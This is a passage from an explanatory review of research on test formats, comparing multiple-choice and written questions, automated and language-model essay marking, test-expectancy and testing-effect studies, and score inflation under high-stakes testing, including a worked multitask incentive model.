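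The AP studies may also have been poorly suited to finding a separate written ability. Pearson and Garavaglia reviewed them for the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a survey that tests samples of American pupils to report on groups. Its designers had spent heavily on long written questions. Pearson and Garavaglia complain that researchers mostly analysed whatever exams already existed. With only a handful of written questions per exam, a factor analysis has little chance of detecting a distinct ability even if there is one. They cite a somewhat better study, in which first-year college students wrote three short essays on separate occasions and took a multiple-choice test of standard English three times. The essays had something in common that the multiple-choice tests didn't measure, though nobody could say what it was.

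Pearson and Garavaglia also argue that precision is only one kind of information. Two tests may rank students identically even if they prompt quite different thinking, and a teacher may learn more from seeing how students go wrong than from a more exact total. They suggest that NAEP test whether written questions are useful in this way by giving subject specialists results from multiple choice, from written questions or from both, then comparing the conclusions they drew about students and the changes in teaching they recommended. If the specialists reached the same conclusions from all three, the written questions would be hard to justify for that purpose.

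None of these calculations includes a test's effect on teaching. Stecher and Klein thought performance tasks might encourage better teaching, and that the challenge was to determine whether they did. A benefit or harm to teaching could easily outweigh a difference of a few hundredths in reliability.

Test developers have mostly kept written questions. Wang and colleagues cite a survey in which 63% of state assessments combined multiple-choice and written questions.

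### What automated marking changes

Marking made up much of the difference in cost, so computers that can mark written answers change the comparison, most of all for short answers. In *An experimental comparison of multiple-choice and short-answer questions on a high-stakes test*, Mee, Pandian and colleagues (2023) took 100 multiple-choice questions from American medical exams and made a second version of each without the options. They randomly assigned the two versions to students sitting a real internal medicine exam. A system based on a language model marked the short answers, and its scores agreed with human scores at an average level of 0.98.

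The short answers took 27% longer, at 105 seconds compared with 83. The British study of 50 clinical questions with and without options had found reliabilities of 0.73 for short answers and 0.69 for multiple choice. Students could answer about 28% more multiple-choice questions in the same time, which by the Spearman–Brown formula would raise 0.69 to 0.74. When a computer does the marking, short answers come close to multiple choice on both time and money.

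Writing the questions remains a problem. Physicians reviewing the short-answer versions rejected 29 of the 100 as too ambiguous to mark fairly, because students had relied on the options to know what sort of answer to give. For example, "What is the best next step in diagnosis?" becomes a very broad question without its list of five laboratory tests.

Texas has used an automated engine since December 2023 to mark open-ended answers on its state tests, with people checking a quarter of the scores. The state's education agency estimates that marking essays by hand would take four to five times as many human markers and cost another $15 million to $20 million a year (Menchaca, *STAAR rescoring requests from Texas schools triple in one year*, 2026). However, schools asked for new marks on 64,489 reading exams in spring 2026, up from 21,620 a year earlier, and human markers raised more than 13,300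 scores. The new scores also improved the state's published ratings of 11 districts and campuses (Menchaca, *11 Texas districts, campuses to see A-F ratings increase*, 2026).

About one request in five therefore led to a higher score, but schools had reason to pick answers that looked undermarked, so this isn't the engine's error rate. The figures also don't show that the engine marks worse than people do. Humans had given 42% of the scores that the state later raised, although they check only a quarter of all scores. But the state may send humans the hardest answers, so the comparison doesn't show which marks better.

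The Texas engine isn't a general-purpose language model, and those models have a mixed record at marking essays. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring*, reviewed 65 studies, most of which used GPT-4 or older models. The usual measure of agreement was quadratic weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements most heavily. It is 0 when markers agree no more than expected by chance and 1 when they agree perfectly. Reported values ranged from 0.00 to 0.97.

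Newer models haven't removed this variation. Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues (2026), in *Machine—human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments*, had GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash mark 761 psychology assignments from three British universities. The best kappa was 0.62 at Cambridge, 0.42 at Nottingham and 0.35 at Manchester Metropolitan, and no model was best at all three. Human markers are a modest standard, since the correlation between two of them ranged from 0.47 to 0.93 in earlier studies of comparable work. The strongest model's rank correlation with human marks at Cambridge, 0.67, falls within that range. The models saw no examples of marked work, so a university that supplied some might get better agreement.

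The kind of error matters as much as the amount. All three models gave the weakest assignments too many marks and the strongest too few, and their marks depended more on linguistic features than human marks did. Adding a second human marker helps because two people's mistakes are partly independent and tend to cancel. Corsi and colleagues found that averaging the three models' marks didn't reliably improve on the best model, because the models made the same mistakes. Cheap marking makes it easy to collect ten marks for every essay, but if those marks share a bias, they will agree with one another and still be wrong.

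Even a perfect automatic marker would leave much of the noise, because some of it comes from which questions happened to come up. Nobody knows exactly how much of the noise in the AP exams comes from the questions and how much from the markers. Powers and Brennan couldn't separate the two because only one person had marked each answer. As an illustration, if a third of the error in the European history essays came from the markers, removing all of it would raise the section's reliability from 0.46 to 0.56, and reaching 0.90 would still take seven times as many essays. The board would save the marking fees, but a student who now writes for one hour would have to write for seven. The extra writing is a burden only for human test takers, since a language model can easily write hundreds of essays.

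Cheap marking lets an exam board get more information from each answer. Pearson and Garavaglia suggested marking the same essay twice, once for its history and once for its writing, but doubted that this would save much while marking cost more than everything else. Computer marking is cheap enough to remove that objection. But both marks would come from the same essay, so a student who was unlucky with the topic could get a lower mark for both.

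## Two sections of a biology course: how the expected exam changes what students learn

Students who take an AP exam prepare for both formats, so their results can't show what preparing for only one would do. In spring 2009 the biologist Kathrin Stanger-Hall taught two sections of an introductory course at the University of Georgia. One section took only multiple-choice exams, and the other took exams that mixed multiple choice with written answers. Stanger-Hall (2012) reports in *Multiple-Choice Exams* that the mixed section did better on the final exam, even on its multiple-choice questions. Psychologists call the effect of an expected test format on studying and learning "test expectancy."

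### How the students studied and scored

The multiple-choice section had 282 students in the study and took four exams of 50 questions each. The mixed section had 192, and each of its exams had 30 multiple-choice questions and three or four short-answer questions, according to the teaching newsletter Faculty Focus. Stanger-Hall gave both sections the same lessons, assignments and study tips, and told both that 25 to 30% of the exam questions would require more than memory. Students didn't know the exam formats when they enrolled.

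Four online surveys asked students how they studied. They listed passive habits, such as highlighting the textbook or rewriting notes, and active ones, such as writing practice questions or closing the notes to check how much they remembered. In three of the four surveys, the mixed section reported more active habits than the other section. The two sections reported about the same number of passive habits and the same amount of study, roughly three hours a week, half of what Stanger-Hall recommended.

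Both sections then answered the same 90 multiple-choice questions on the final, none of which had appeared on an earlier exam.

| Questions on the final | Multiple-choice section | Mixed section | Gap, in questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 higher-level | 59.5% | 64.4% | 1.4 |
| 61 lower-level | 66.5% | 68.8% | 1.4 |
| All 90 | 64.2% | 67.4% | 2.8 |

Faculty Focus quotes Stanger-Hall attributing the gap mostly to the higher-level questions. The percentage gap was about twice as wide on those questions, but there were about twice as many lower-level ones, so each kind accounts for half of the 2.8 extra correct answers. The lower-level difference was marginally significant.

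Students in the multiple-choice section had answered 200 multiple-choice questions on earlier exams, compared with 120 for students in the mixed section. If familiarity with the format mattered most, the multiple-choice section should have scored higher.

Students in the mixed section rated the fairness of grading much lower than students in the multiple-choice section did. Stanger-Hall suspects that written answers made their reasoning mistakes more obvious to them, and that they resented having a different exam from the other section. A department that judged the mixed exam by these ratings would probably have dropped it. But 72% of students in the mixed section agreed that they saw the value of learning at every level, from facts to critical thinking, compared with 57% in the multiple-choice section.

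### How much two classes can show

Stanger-Hall compared whole sections without randomly assigning students to them. Students enrolled without knowing the exam format, so those who liked writing can't have sought out the mixed section. But the sections may have differed in other ways, such as when they met or their students' other courses. The mixed section was also smaller, which may have helped its students. Stanger-Hall adjusted for grade averages and gender, but couldn't adjust for unmeasured differences.

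The number of students makes the evidence look stronger than it is. Suppose individual scores have a standard deviation of 13 points. With 474 students assigned at random to the two sections, a gap of 3.1 points or more would arise by chance only about one time in a hundred. But if section averages also vary for reasons unrelated to the exam, with a standard deviation of 2 points, two sections with identical exams would differ by at least 3.1 points about three times in ten. Lowering that chance much would require more sections, because adding students to the same two would hardly change it.

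Students' study habits changed as one would expect if the exams were responsible, which makes the result more credible. *A Comparison of Study Behaviors and Metacognitive Evaluation Used by Biology Students*, a survey of 1,140 students, also found that those who used active habits did better on exams. But both studies rely on students' self-reports, and good students may study actively whatever exam they expect.

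### Choosing what to learn

Someone preparing for a test has to decide what to pay attention to and how to memorise it, which psychologists call encoding. In *Adaptive and qualitative changes in encoding strategy with experience*, Finley (2010) used experiments to examine whether people adapt their encoding to the test they expect. Finley and Aaron Benjamin published the experiments as an article in 2012.

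In the first experiment, undergraduates studied lists of word pairs, such as "trumpet" and "planet". After each list, one group saw the first word of each pair and tried to supply the second. The other group tried to recall the second words without prompts. After four rounds, some students in each group took the test they were used to and others took the other group's test.

On both tests, the people who had expected that test did better than those who hadn't. Extra effort alone can't explain this, because the group that tried harder should have done better on both. Rivers, in *How Test Expectancy Promotes Learning*, describes the strategies behind the result. People who expected prompts linked the two words in each pair, for example by picturing a trumpet blowing out little planets. People who expected no prompts tended to memorise only the second words.

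The experiment shows that learners adapt to a test, but not that multiple choice leads them to learn less, because neither test was multiple choice. *Test expectancy and memory for important information* comes closer to testing whether it does. Its participants studied words worth between 1 and 10 points each, and half of them expected a recognition test, which only required them to identify words they had seen. When this half unexpectedly had to recall the words, they remembered fewer of the valuable ones than participants who had expected recall. Even on later lists, when they knew a recall test was coming, they still paid less attention to the points. In a second experiment the researchers made the recognition tests harder, and the gap between the groups narrowed.

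The expected exam seems to affect lecture notes in a similar way. *Questions for Assessing Higher-Order Cognitive Skills* cites a 1990 study by Nolen and Haladyna in which students who expected multiple choice noted facts and details, while those who expected an essay noted main ideas. But *The Effects of Test Expectancy on Processing and Memory of Prose* (McDaniel, Blischak and Challis, 1994) found that people who expected any specific test remembered more of the important information in a passage than people who were just told to learn it. So expecting multiple choice may be worse than expecting an essay for some purposes, but still better than not knowing what to expect.

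### Time and effort

An expected exam could also change how long students study. In Finley's third experiment, people learned to divide their study time to suit the coming test. Students in Stanger-Hall's two sections reported studying the same number of hours, so extra time probably doesn't explain their results, though they may not have remembered their hours accurately.

Expecting a test can also help people learn more in the same time. Rivers describes an experiment in which students studied five lists of words and recalled each list right after studying it. Those who knew that a final test would cover all five lists did better on it, even though no one could restudy.

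Expecting an easier test can make students do worse on a later, harder one. In *Expectancy of an open-book test decreases performance on a delayed closed-book test*, Agarwal and Roediger compared students who expected to have the passages in front of them during a test with students who expected to work from memory. The first group did worse on a later test without the passages. A multiple-choice question is a little like an open book because the answer is on the page, but students still have to know which option it is.

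### Weaker results in classrooms

The idea that students should prepare as if for an essay is old. In 1934 the psychologist George Meyer reported that students who expected an essay test did better on both essay and multiple-choice tests than those who expected multiple choice. Later classroom studies often found no such advantage. In 1971, for example, A. Ralph Hakstian led students to expect an essay exam, an objective exam or a combination, and found no reliable differences in how they prepared or how well they did.

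Lundeberg and Fox compared laboratory and classroom evidence in a 1991 meta-analysis. In the laboratory, people who expected a recall test typically did better on both recall and recognition tests. This advantage didn't appear in classrooms, according to the entry "test expectancy effect" in Loterre, a French scientific thesaurus. Rivers cites the same meta-analysis as evidence that students do best on the kind of test they expect. Rivers also describes a more recent experiment in which students read chapters of a psychology textbook, expecting either a multiple-choice or an essay test. They did better on the format they expected, both immediately and two weeks later.

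The laboratory results suggest that students would do better on a multiple-choice test if their teacher told them to expect an essay instead, but the classroom results suggest that the teacher should be honest about the format.

Several differences could explain why results were weaker in classrooms. A laboratory participant studies one list for a few minutes with a single purpose, while a student in a course also has lectures, homework, friends' notes and habits from years of earlier exams. Announcing a format may not be enough to change those habits. *Improving encoding strategies as a function of test knowledge and experience* (Storm, Hickman and Bjork, 2016) builds on earlier work in which people read a passage more effectively after taking a fill-in-the-blank test on a previous one. Rivers concludes from this research that taking a test changes how people study more than being told about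 it does. Stanger-Hall's students took four exams in their format over a semester, which might explain why she found an effect and Hakstian didn't.

Her result still doesn't fit the classroom pattern well. Students in the multiple-choice section got the format they expected, yet did worse than students who had prepared partly for short-answer questions. Either the short-answer format led students to prepare more thoroughly, or those questions demanded a kind of thinking that the multiple-choice section had less reason to practise.

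### Harder questions in the same format

Jensen, McDaniel and colleagues (2014), in *Teaching to the Test…or Testing to Teach*, varied the level of thinking that exam questions required but kept the format the same. They studied two sections, of 84 and 85 students, of a biology course for students majoring in other subjects. The same instructor taught both sections through exploration and problem-solving. Students took a ten-question quiz about once a week and three exams of 100 multiple-choice questions during the semester.

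All the questions in one section asked students to remember facts, while in the other they had to apply facts to a new situation, analyse data or evaluate a claim. For example, an exam in the first section asked for the human haploid number, which is the number of chromosomes in a sperm or egg cell (23). An exam in the second gave the weight of the DNA in a human sperm cell as 3.3 picograms and asked what a typical chromosome weighs. The two questions are equally easy to mark, but to answer the second, a student has to remember the number 23 and also realise that they need to divide 3.3 by it, which gives about 0.14 picograms.

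Both sections then took the same multiple-choice final, with 20 memory questions and 21 harder ones. The section used to harder questions did better on the harder ones, 46% to 41%. It also did better on the memory questions, 63% to 59%, even though the other section had been tested on facts all semester. We would not expect this if students learned only what their exams rewarded. Jensen and colleagues suggest that preparing to use a fact also helps students remember it.

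Like Stanger-Hall's study, this one is weakened by having only one section per condition. The section with harder exams also started ahead, averaging 19.4 out of 24 on a test of scientific reasoning, compared with 17.8 for the memory section. The percentages above are adjusted for this, but a short test measures reasoning imprecisely, so the adjustment probably removed only part of the advantage. Jensen and colleagues couldn't tell whether the gain came from studying differently or from answering harder questions during the semester. They could largely rule out extra help from teaching assistants as the cause, since students in the memory section went over their exams with assistants more often.

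The students were not used to this kind of test. Jensen and colleagues cite a survey of 77 introductory biology courses in which 93% of the questions tested only recall or basic understanding. They describe the students who took the harder exams as extremely dissatisfied, and some students wrote angry comments. But when asked whether the course's tests were a good measure of learning, the two sections gave nearly the same average ratings, 5.3 and 5.5 out of 8.

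In *The Greatest Learning Return on Your Pedagogical Investment*, Holt, Young and colleagues (2015) looked for the same effect across many more classes and didn't find it. They followed 1,114 students in 15 sections of introductory biology, taught by nine instructors. They rated the level of thinking required by 2,656 exam and quiz questions, and tested the students' higher-level skills in the first and last weeks of the course. The level of the exam questions didn't explain how much students improved, but the degree to which lessons centred on students' own activity did.

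This is a useful check on Jensen's result, but the evidence is weaker than it looks from the number of students. Six instructors each used the same exams in two sections, so the 15 sections provide only nine different sets of exam questions. Instructors also differ in many ways besides their exams, so an observational study can miss a real effect as well as find a false one. The two results may also be compatible, because Jensen's students spent their lessons solving problems, and harder exams might help mainly when lessons have prepared students for them.

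The two experiments suggest that the thinking a question requires matters at least as much as its format. Jensen got gains about as large as Stanger-Hall's without adding any written questions to the exams. If Stanger-Hall's short-answer questions were more demanding than the multiple-choice questions they replaced, that could explain her result. Separating the effects of format and difficulty would take a study with four conditions, easy and hard questions in each format, and several classes in each condition.

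A written question can be undemanding. *Unlocking Instructors' Assessment Insights* (2025) describes research on general chemistry courses in which calculations were the most common kind of exam question. Many calculations in such courses follow a routine that students can learn without understanding the chemistry. Still, teachers may find it easier to write a demanding short-answer question than a demanding multiple-choice one, which needs several wrong options that appeal to students who misunderstand the material.

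### Exams as practice

Taking a test can improve learning even if it doesn't change how students study, because retrieving something from memory makes it easier to retrieve later. Psychologists call this the testing effect. In an experiment by Roediger and Karpicke, people studied one passage twice, and studied another once and then took a test on it. A week later they remembered much more of the passage they had been tested on. This mechanism is probably the closest of the three to RLVR, since a language model makes repeated attempts at problems but doesn't plan its own studying.

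*Testing (Quizzing) Boosts Classroom Learning* (Yang, Luo and colleagues, 2021) combined 222 classroom studies with 48,478 students. Quizzes raised achievement by 0.50 standard deviations on average, enough for a typical student who took quizzes to outscore about 69% of those who didn't. Some of this gain comes from seeing the material again. Yang and colleagues cite an earlier meta-analysis in which practice tests had an advantage of 0.93 standard deviations over doing nothing or doing something unrelated, but only 0.51 over restudying.

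In that earlier work, *Rethinking the Use of Tests*, Adesope, Trevisan and Sundararajan (2017) found a surprisingly large benefit from practice with multiple choice. It averaged 0.70 standard deviations, compared with 0.48 for short-answer questions and 0.62 for free recall. Rowland (2014), in *The Effect of Testing Versus Restudy on Retention*, found roughly the opposite, with a benefit of 0.82 for free recall and 0.72 for recall with a prompt, but only 0.36 for multiple choice and other recognition tests.

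Rowland's meta-analysis included only comparisons with restudying, whereas the one by Adesope and colleagues also included comparisons with no further study, which make any kind of practice look better. If their multiple-choice studies used that easier comparison more often than their studies of other formats did, multiple-choice practice would look more effective than it is. Both meta-analyses also compare formats across experiments that differ in other ways, such as the material and how long people had to remember it. Experiments that assign people to different formats within one study are more informative. Adesope and colleagues describe one by Kang, McDermott and Roediger (2007), in which short-answer practice led to better results than multiple-choice practice, whichever format the final test used.

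Kang's result is also evidence against the idea that practice works best when it matches the final test. Rowland likewise found that matching made no significant difference. But Yang and colleagues found that quizzes in real courses helped more when they had the same format as the final exam. Matching may matter more in classrooms because students also learn from a quiz what kind of exam to prepare for. Another possible explanation is that quizzes with the same format as the exam tend to resemble it in other ways, such as covering the same facts.

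Direct practice probably explains little of Stanger-Hall's result. Over the semester, the mixed section wrote 12 to 16 short answers and answered 80 fewer multiple-choice questions than the other section. Writing so few answers seems unlikely to have taught students enough to improve their scores on 90 new questions. The studying they did to prepare for those answers is a more plausible cause.

### Learning the wrong options

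A drawback of multiple-choice practice is that most of the options students read are false, and a student who chooses a tempting wrong option is in effect practising a mistake. In 2005 Roediger and Marsh gave students a multiple-choice test and later asked them for the same facts without options, warning them not to guess. The first test helped students give more correct answers, but they also gave some of its wrong options as answers, and did so more often when it had listed more of them.

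Students can also learn correct information from distractors. Little and colleagues (2012) wrote pairs of questions with the same options, so that a plausible wrong answer to one question was the right answer to the other. Practising one question improved people's answers to the other, presumably because they had thought about why the tempting option was wrong. This depends on the distractors being plausible, since a student can dismiss an absurd one without recalling anything.

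Telling students the right answers reduces the harm. Adesope and colleagues cite work by Butler and Roediger showing that feedback lets students correct errors and retain what they got right. In Rowland's meta-analysis, the average benefit of testing was 0.73 with feedback and 0.39 without. Feedback is easy to give on a weekly quiz but harder on an important exam, because a teacher who returns the questions may have to write new ones the next year. The instructor in Jensen's study never discussed the exams in class or let students take them home, and only about half the students saw a teaching assistant about them. The others may never have found out which answers they got wrong.

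## A school district that changed its test: how much of a score gain was learning?

Teachers also prepare for the test they expect, and when a district keeps the same test for years, they have time to learn what is on it. In 1987 a large, high-poverty urban district in the United States replaced one commercial multiple-choice test with another. Third-graders' mathematics scores fell by about half a school year and then climbed back. In 1990 Koretz, Linn and colleagues gave pupils the old test again and found that scores on it had fallen (*The Effects of High-Stakes Testing On Achievement*, 1991).

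### Scores on the old and new tests

People in the district saw the tests as high-stakes, meaning that the results had consequences for pupils, teachers or schools. The district reported scores as grade equivalents, which give the year and month of school at which a typical pupil reaches a score. A typical third-grader would score 3.7 in spring, when the district tested. Koretz and colleagues gave the old test to 840 pupils in randomly chosen classes at 36 schools. These are the results for the median school:

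| Subject | Old test, 1986 | New test, 1987 | New test, 1990 | Old test again, 1990 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 4.25 | 3.7 | 4.3 | 3.83 |
| Reading | 3.8 | 3.0 | 3.1 | 3.4 |

Part of the drop in 1987 came from harder norms, because the new test compared pupils with a more recent national sample. By 1990 the schools had made up the whole loss in mathematics on the new test, but they scored about four months below their 1986 result on the old one. The old test's 1990 score of 3.83 becomes 3.7 when converted to norms about as recent as the new test's, which puts it six months below the new test's score.

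The median school therefore scored 3.7 both in 1987, on a test new to its teachers, and in 1990, on a test they had stopped using. By this comparison, none of the six-month gain in between was learning that carried over to another test. The estimate is rough because the two tests' grade-equivalent scales differ and some teachers may still have remembered the old test.

Some schools had much larger gaps. One scored more than three years lower on the old test than on the new one, and five of the 36 scored at least a year lower. Only five schools scored higher on the old test, none by more than about three months.

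Reading scores followed a different pattern. They fell by eight months when the district introduced the new test and had regained only one month by 1990. Scores on the old test had dropped by about four months since 1986, as in mathematics, but with up-to-date norms the median school did about equally well on both tests in 1990. Scores on the new reading test had hardly risen, so there was little gain that could have been inflated.

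### Why a second test reveals inflation

A test can ask about only a small part of a subject. Suppose a year of mathematics has ten equally important topics, pupils start out scoring 60% on each, and the test covers the same four every year. Teachers move time from the other six topics to these four, so scores rise to 80% on the tested topics and fall to 50% on the rest. The official result goes up by 20 points, but the average over all ten topics goes up by only two, from 60% to 62%. A second test covering all ten, which researchers call an audit test, would show the smaller gain, but only if teachers had no reason to prepare for it.

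The lack of stakes is also the method's main weakness, because pupils may not try hard on a test that doesn't count. Koretz and colleagues checked for this by giving about 135 pupils a parallel form of the new test, with different questions of the same kind, a few weeks after the official one. Lack of effort would have lowered scores on this form too, but the median mathematics score was 4.8, compared with 4.9 on the official test, and the reading and vocabulary results were just as close. However, taking the official test had given the pupils practice, which could have hidden some loss of effort.

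The researchers also considered whether the schools' intake had changed. Scores on the old test tended to fall more at schools where the share of minority pupils rose, but on average that share hardly changed, so it can't explain the overall decline.

Comparing the same pupils on both tests gave a similar result. In mathematics, the median pupil was at the 67th national percentile on the new test and the 51st on the old one, a gap of seven months. A separate group of 707 pupils took an alternative mathematics test that the researchers wrote to match the new test's content. It included open-ended questions and multiple-choice questions with more than one right answer. These questions are harder, so the researchers adjusted the scores using results from two districts where teachers weren't under pressure to prepare pupils for the new test. The pupils still scored seven months lower on the alternative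 test. In reading, the gap was three months.

The education researcher Richard Phelps disputes this interpretation in *Source of Lake Wobegon*. The title refers to a finding from the 1980s that almost every American state reported above-average scores. Phelps objects that nobody outside the project knows which district or tests the 1991 study used, and he blames lax test security for inflated scores. His objection to the secrecy is fair, since nobody can repeat a study of an unnamed district, though few districts would have taken part under their own names. The parallel form is evidence against his security explanation, at least in this district. If pupils had seen the official questions in advance, or teachers had corrected their answer sheets, scores should have been much lower on the parallel form's fresh questions, but they weren't.

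### Where a gain can come from

In *Toward a framework for validating gains under high-stakes conditions*, Koretz, McCaffrey and Hamilton (2001) classify kinds of test preparation by how they are likely to affect what a score gain means. Extra teaching is the least troubling source of gains. If a teacher adds half an hour of fractions after school, pupils should do better on any reasonable test of fractions.

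Reallocation moves teaching time towards what the test covers. A teacher might skip measuring with a ruler because it is never tested, and spend the week on subtraction, which is always on the test. The pupils do get better at subtraction. Whether their higher score is misleading depends on how much the people reading it care about measuring.

Coaching targets incidental features of the questions. *Auditing for Score Inflation Using Self-Monitoring Assessments* (Koretz, Jennings and colleagues, 2016) gives an example from geometry. Pupils can't easily work out square roots by hand, so questions on Pythagoras' theorem usually involve triangles with whole-number sides, most often 3, 4 and 5. Some teachers tell pupils to memorise the most common sets of numbers. A pupil who sees sides of 3 and 4 can then answer 5 without knowing the theorem, but won't be able to find the third side when the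 other two are 4 and 6.

Cheating raises scores without teaching anything. In 1989 a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, was caught giving ninth-grade geography students the answers to a statewide test of basic skills. *Test-score inflation can boost graduation rates but comes with consequences* (Andrews, 2016) reports that graders of New York's high-school exit exams raised the scores of 40% of the students who had just missed passing, some perhaps out of kindness. IZA World of Labor's *How manipulating test scores affects school accountability and student achievement* recommends using independent markers or outside monitors. Such security can prevent much of the cheating, but it doesn't prevent coaching or reallocation, which break no rules.

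### How teachers respond

Most evidence on what happens in classrooms comes from interviews and observation. *High-Stakes Testing and Curricular Control* (Au, 2007) combined 49 such studies of American schools. In 34 of them, teachers or schools cut back on some material because of a high-stakes test, usually subjects the test didn't cover. A Colorado teacher said science and social studies didn't get taught because the district wanted a focus on reading, writing and mathematics. In 24 studies, teachers broke knowledge into small pieces that matched the test, and in 32 they lectured more or gave more direct instruction. A Massachusetts teacher compared the resulting writing lessons to "paint-by-numbers."

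A minority of the studies found the opposite. Fourteen reported that teachers added material, and six that they made lessons more centred on students' own activity. New York's history exam, for instance, included an essay based on historical documents, and some teachers responded by teaching students how to read sources critically. Teachers in Minnesota said their state's tests were well designed and didn't push them towards drill. Au concludes that a test's effect on teaching depends heavily on how the test is built.

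These figures count studies, not teachers, so they don't mean that 69% of teachers narrowed what they taught. Researchers who study high-stakes testing also tend to look for changes, and Au often couldn't tell whether a change lasted all year or only for the weeks before the test. The harm to lessons may also be modest. Blazar and Pollard (2017), in *Does test preparation mean low quality instruction*, found that test preparation was associated with lower-quality mathematics teaching, but the difference was smaller than critics of testing often suggest.

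Accountability can also raise achievement. Dee and Jacob (2011), in *The Impact of No Child Left Behind on Student Achievement*, studied the federal law that made every state test its pupils and judge schools by the results. Using NAEP scores, they compared states that had no such system before the law with states that already had one. They estimated that the law raised fourth-graders' mathematics scores by about 0.23 standard deviations by 2007, and found no gain in fourth-grade reading. The mathematics gain was probably real learning, because schools had little reason to prepare for NAEP.

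The evidence from Chicago is less encouraging. In the 1990s, Chicago began holding schools and pupils accountable for test scores and stopped promoting pupils automatically to the next grade. Scores rose sharply compared with earlier trends and with other large Midwestern cities. But in research he describes in *High Stakes in Chicago* (Education Next), Jacob found that younger pupils did no better on a state exam that carried no consequences.

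Gains on a high-stakes test can therefore be partly real and partly inflated. Koretz and colleagues cite studies in which scores on state tests rose two to six times as much as scores on NAEP. If NAEP is a fair measure, between a sixth and a half of those gains were real.

### When rewarding one task harms another

The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom developed a general model of this problem in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991). Their leading example is paying teachers by test scores. A teacher divides effort between basic skills, which the test measures, and higher-order thinking, which it doesn't. The effect of a bonus for test scores depends on whether work on one task makes work on the other harder or easier.

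Suppose a teacher spends x hours a week on basic skills and y hours on thinking. Each extra hour on a task is more tiring the more hours the teacher already spends on either task, but the teacher also gets some satisfaction from the work, worth 6 units an hour. The teacher adds hours to each task until the burden of one more hour (on the left) equals the reward for it (on the right):

x + 0.5y = 6 + bonus

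y + 0.5x = 6

Without a bonus, the teacher spends 4 hours on basic skills and 4 on thinking. With a bonus of 3 units per hour of basic skills, the teacher spends 8 hours on basic skills and 2 on thinking. Total work rises from 8 hours to 10 and test scores rise, but pupils get half as much practice in thinking. Economists call two tasks substitutes when rewarding one reduces the effort spent on the other.

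Now suppose that the tasks support each other, perhaps because pupils who calculate fluently are easier to lead through a hard problem. Each hour on one task then makes the other less tiring. To keep the starting point the same, let the teacher's satisfaction be worth 2 units an hour:

x − 0.5y = 2 + bonus

y − 0.5x = 2

The teacher again starts with 4 hours each on basic skills and thinking. The same bonus now leads to 8 hours on basic skills and 6 on thinking, so rewarding the measured task also increases the time spent on the other.

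Holmström and Milgrom also derive the best size for the bonus. Let v be the value to the school of an extra hour of basic skills and w the value of an extra hour of thinking. For the teacher whose tasks are substitutes, their formula becomes

best bonus = (v − 0.5w) ÷ (1 + 0.75k)

Here k is larger when scores are noisier or the teacher more strongly dislikes unpredictable pay. If scores contain no noise, k is 0. In that case, if an hour on either task is worth 6 units, the best bonus is 3. If an hour of thinking is worth 12 instead, the best bonus is 0, even though the test measures basic skills perfectly. If the tasks support each other, the minus sign becomes a plus, and the best bonus is 9 when an hour on either task is worth 6.

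In the extreme case where an hour on either task is equally tiring, whatever the mix, any bonus draws all of the teacher's effort to the measured task. If the unmeasured task is essential, a fixed salary is then best. Holmström and Milgrom note that critics of performance pay for teachers had argued for this. The argument assumes that teachers will do some unmeasured work without extra pay, which is why the equations include satisfaction. Another solution is to split the job, so that one teacher is paid by results to teach basic skills and another is paid a salary to teach thinking.

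Au's synthesis suggests that schools more often treat the tasks as substitutes, since narrowing was much more common than expansion. But whether the same two tasks are substitutes can depend on the design of the test. For example, a teacher who prepares students for an essay on historical documents has to teach some history and some reasoning together. The numerical example also assumes that the score accurately measures basic skills. If coaching is an easier way to raise the score, the bonus may pay for memorised triangles without improving basic skills.

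### Format, predictability or stakes?

The 1991 study gives little support to the common criticism that multiple choice is to blame for inflated scores. Both of the district's tests were ordinary multiple choice, yet gains on one didn't carry over to the other. In mathematics, the alternative test, which included some open-ended questions, showed the same seven-month gap as the old test. If pupils had mainly learned tricks for handling answer options, we would expect the alternative test to show a bigger gap. However, different pupils took the two tests, so the comparison could miss a small effect of format.

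Written tests can also lead to narrow preparation. Au describes how the researcher George Hillocks compared writing exams in five states and found that poorly designed ones encouraged a mechanical five-paragraph essay. Students had to write every word themselves, but their teachers knew which essay structure would score well.

The evidence against predictable questions is stronger. Jennings and Bearak, in *"Teaching to the Test" in the NCLB Era* (2014), found that students did better on questions about skills that had made up a larger share of their state's test in earlier years. They infer that teachers had concentrated on those skills. Another possible explanation is that test writers favour the skills that schools would emphasise anyway. That explanation fits less well with the gains in New York, where research cited by Koretz and colleagues shows that Black and Hispanic students narrowed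 the gap with white students on the state's mathematics tests mainly through questions on predictably tested skills.

Some predictability is deliberate, because an exam board can compare scores across years more accurately if each year's test resembles the last. New papers are also expensive and difficult to write, so it is easier to stay close to one that works, Koretz told Tes, an education magazine.

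The effect of stakes is harder to separate from that of predictability, because teachers have little reason to study the patterns in a low-stakes test. When a school's rating depends on how many pupils pass, teachers gain most by concentrating on pupils just below the pass mark. The clearest evidence is Koretz and colleagues' report that these pupils make more progress than others on high-stakes tests, but not on low-stakes ones. Stakes seem to give schools a reason to prepare pupils narrowly, and predictable questions make it possible. Multiple choice adds a few tricks of its own, such as trying each option in turn, but the district's results suggest that these weren't the main problem.

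Matching a test closely to the official curriculum doesn't solve this, because the test still has to leave out most of the curriculum. Koretz (2005), in *Alignment, high stakes, and the inflation of test scores*, recommends redesigning tests to make inflation harder, setting targets that schools can reach, and evaluating schools by several measures and by professional judgement.

New York tried one such redesign after scores on its own eighth-grade mathematics test rose nearly seven times as much in three years as the state's NAEP scores did in four. The state's education commissioner admitted that the results were misleading and promised less predictable tests. Researchers then added audit questions to the state tests themselves, an approach called a self-monitoring assessment. An audit question covers the same skill as the usual questions but avoids their pattern. For example, an audit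 question on Pythagoras' theorem might have an answer that isn't a whole number and let pupils use a calculator. Pupils whose teachers had drilled the usual pattern should do well on the ordinary questions but poorly on these.

In many of the trials, the gap between ordinary and audit questions was wider where the researchers expected more inflation, such as in high-poverty schools and among pupils who had just missed the pass mark the year before. In other trials they found no such pattern. The trials were weak tests, since in one of the three studies each pupil saw only four audit questions. An audit question also stops being useful once it appears every year, so an exam board has to keep writing new ones.

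Texas has changed the format instead. A 2019 law limited multiple choice to 75% of the questions on state tests, starting in the 2022–23 school year. Students now have to produce more of their answers, but the new questions could still become as predictable as the old ones.

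## The 1989 proposal to judge tests by their effects on teaching

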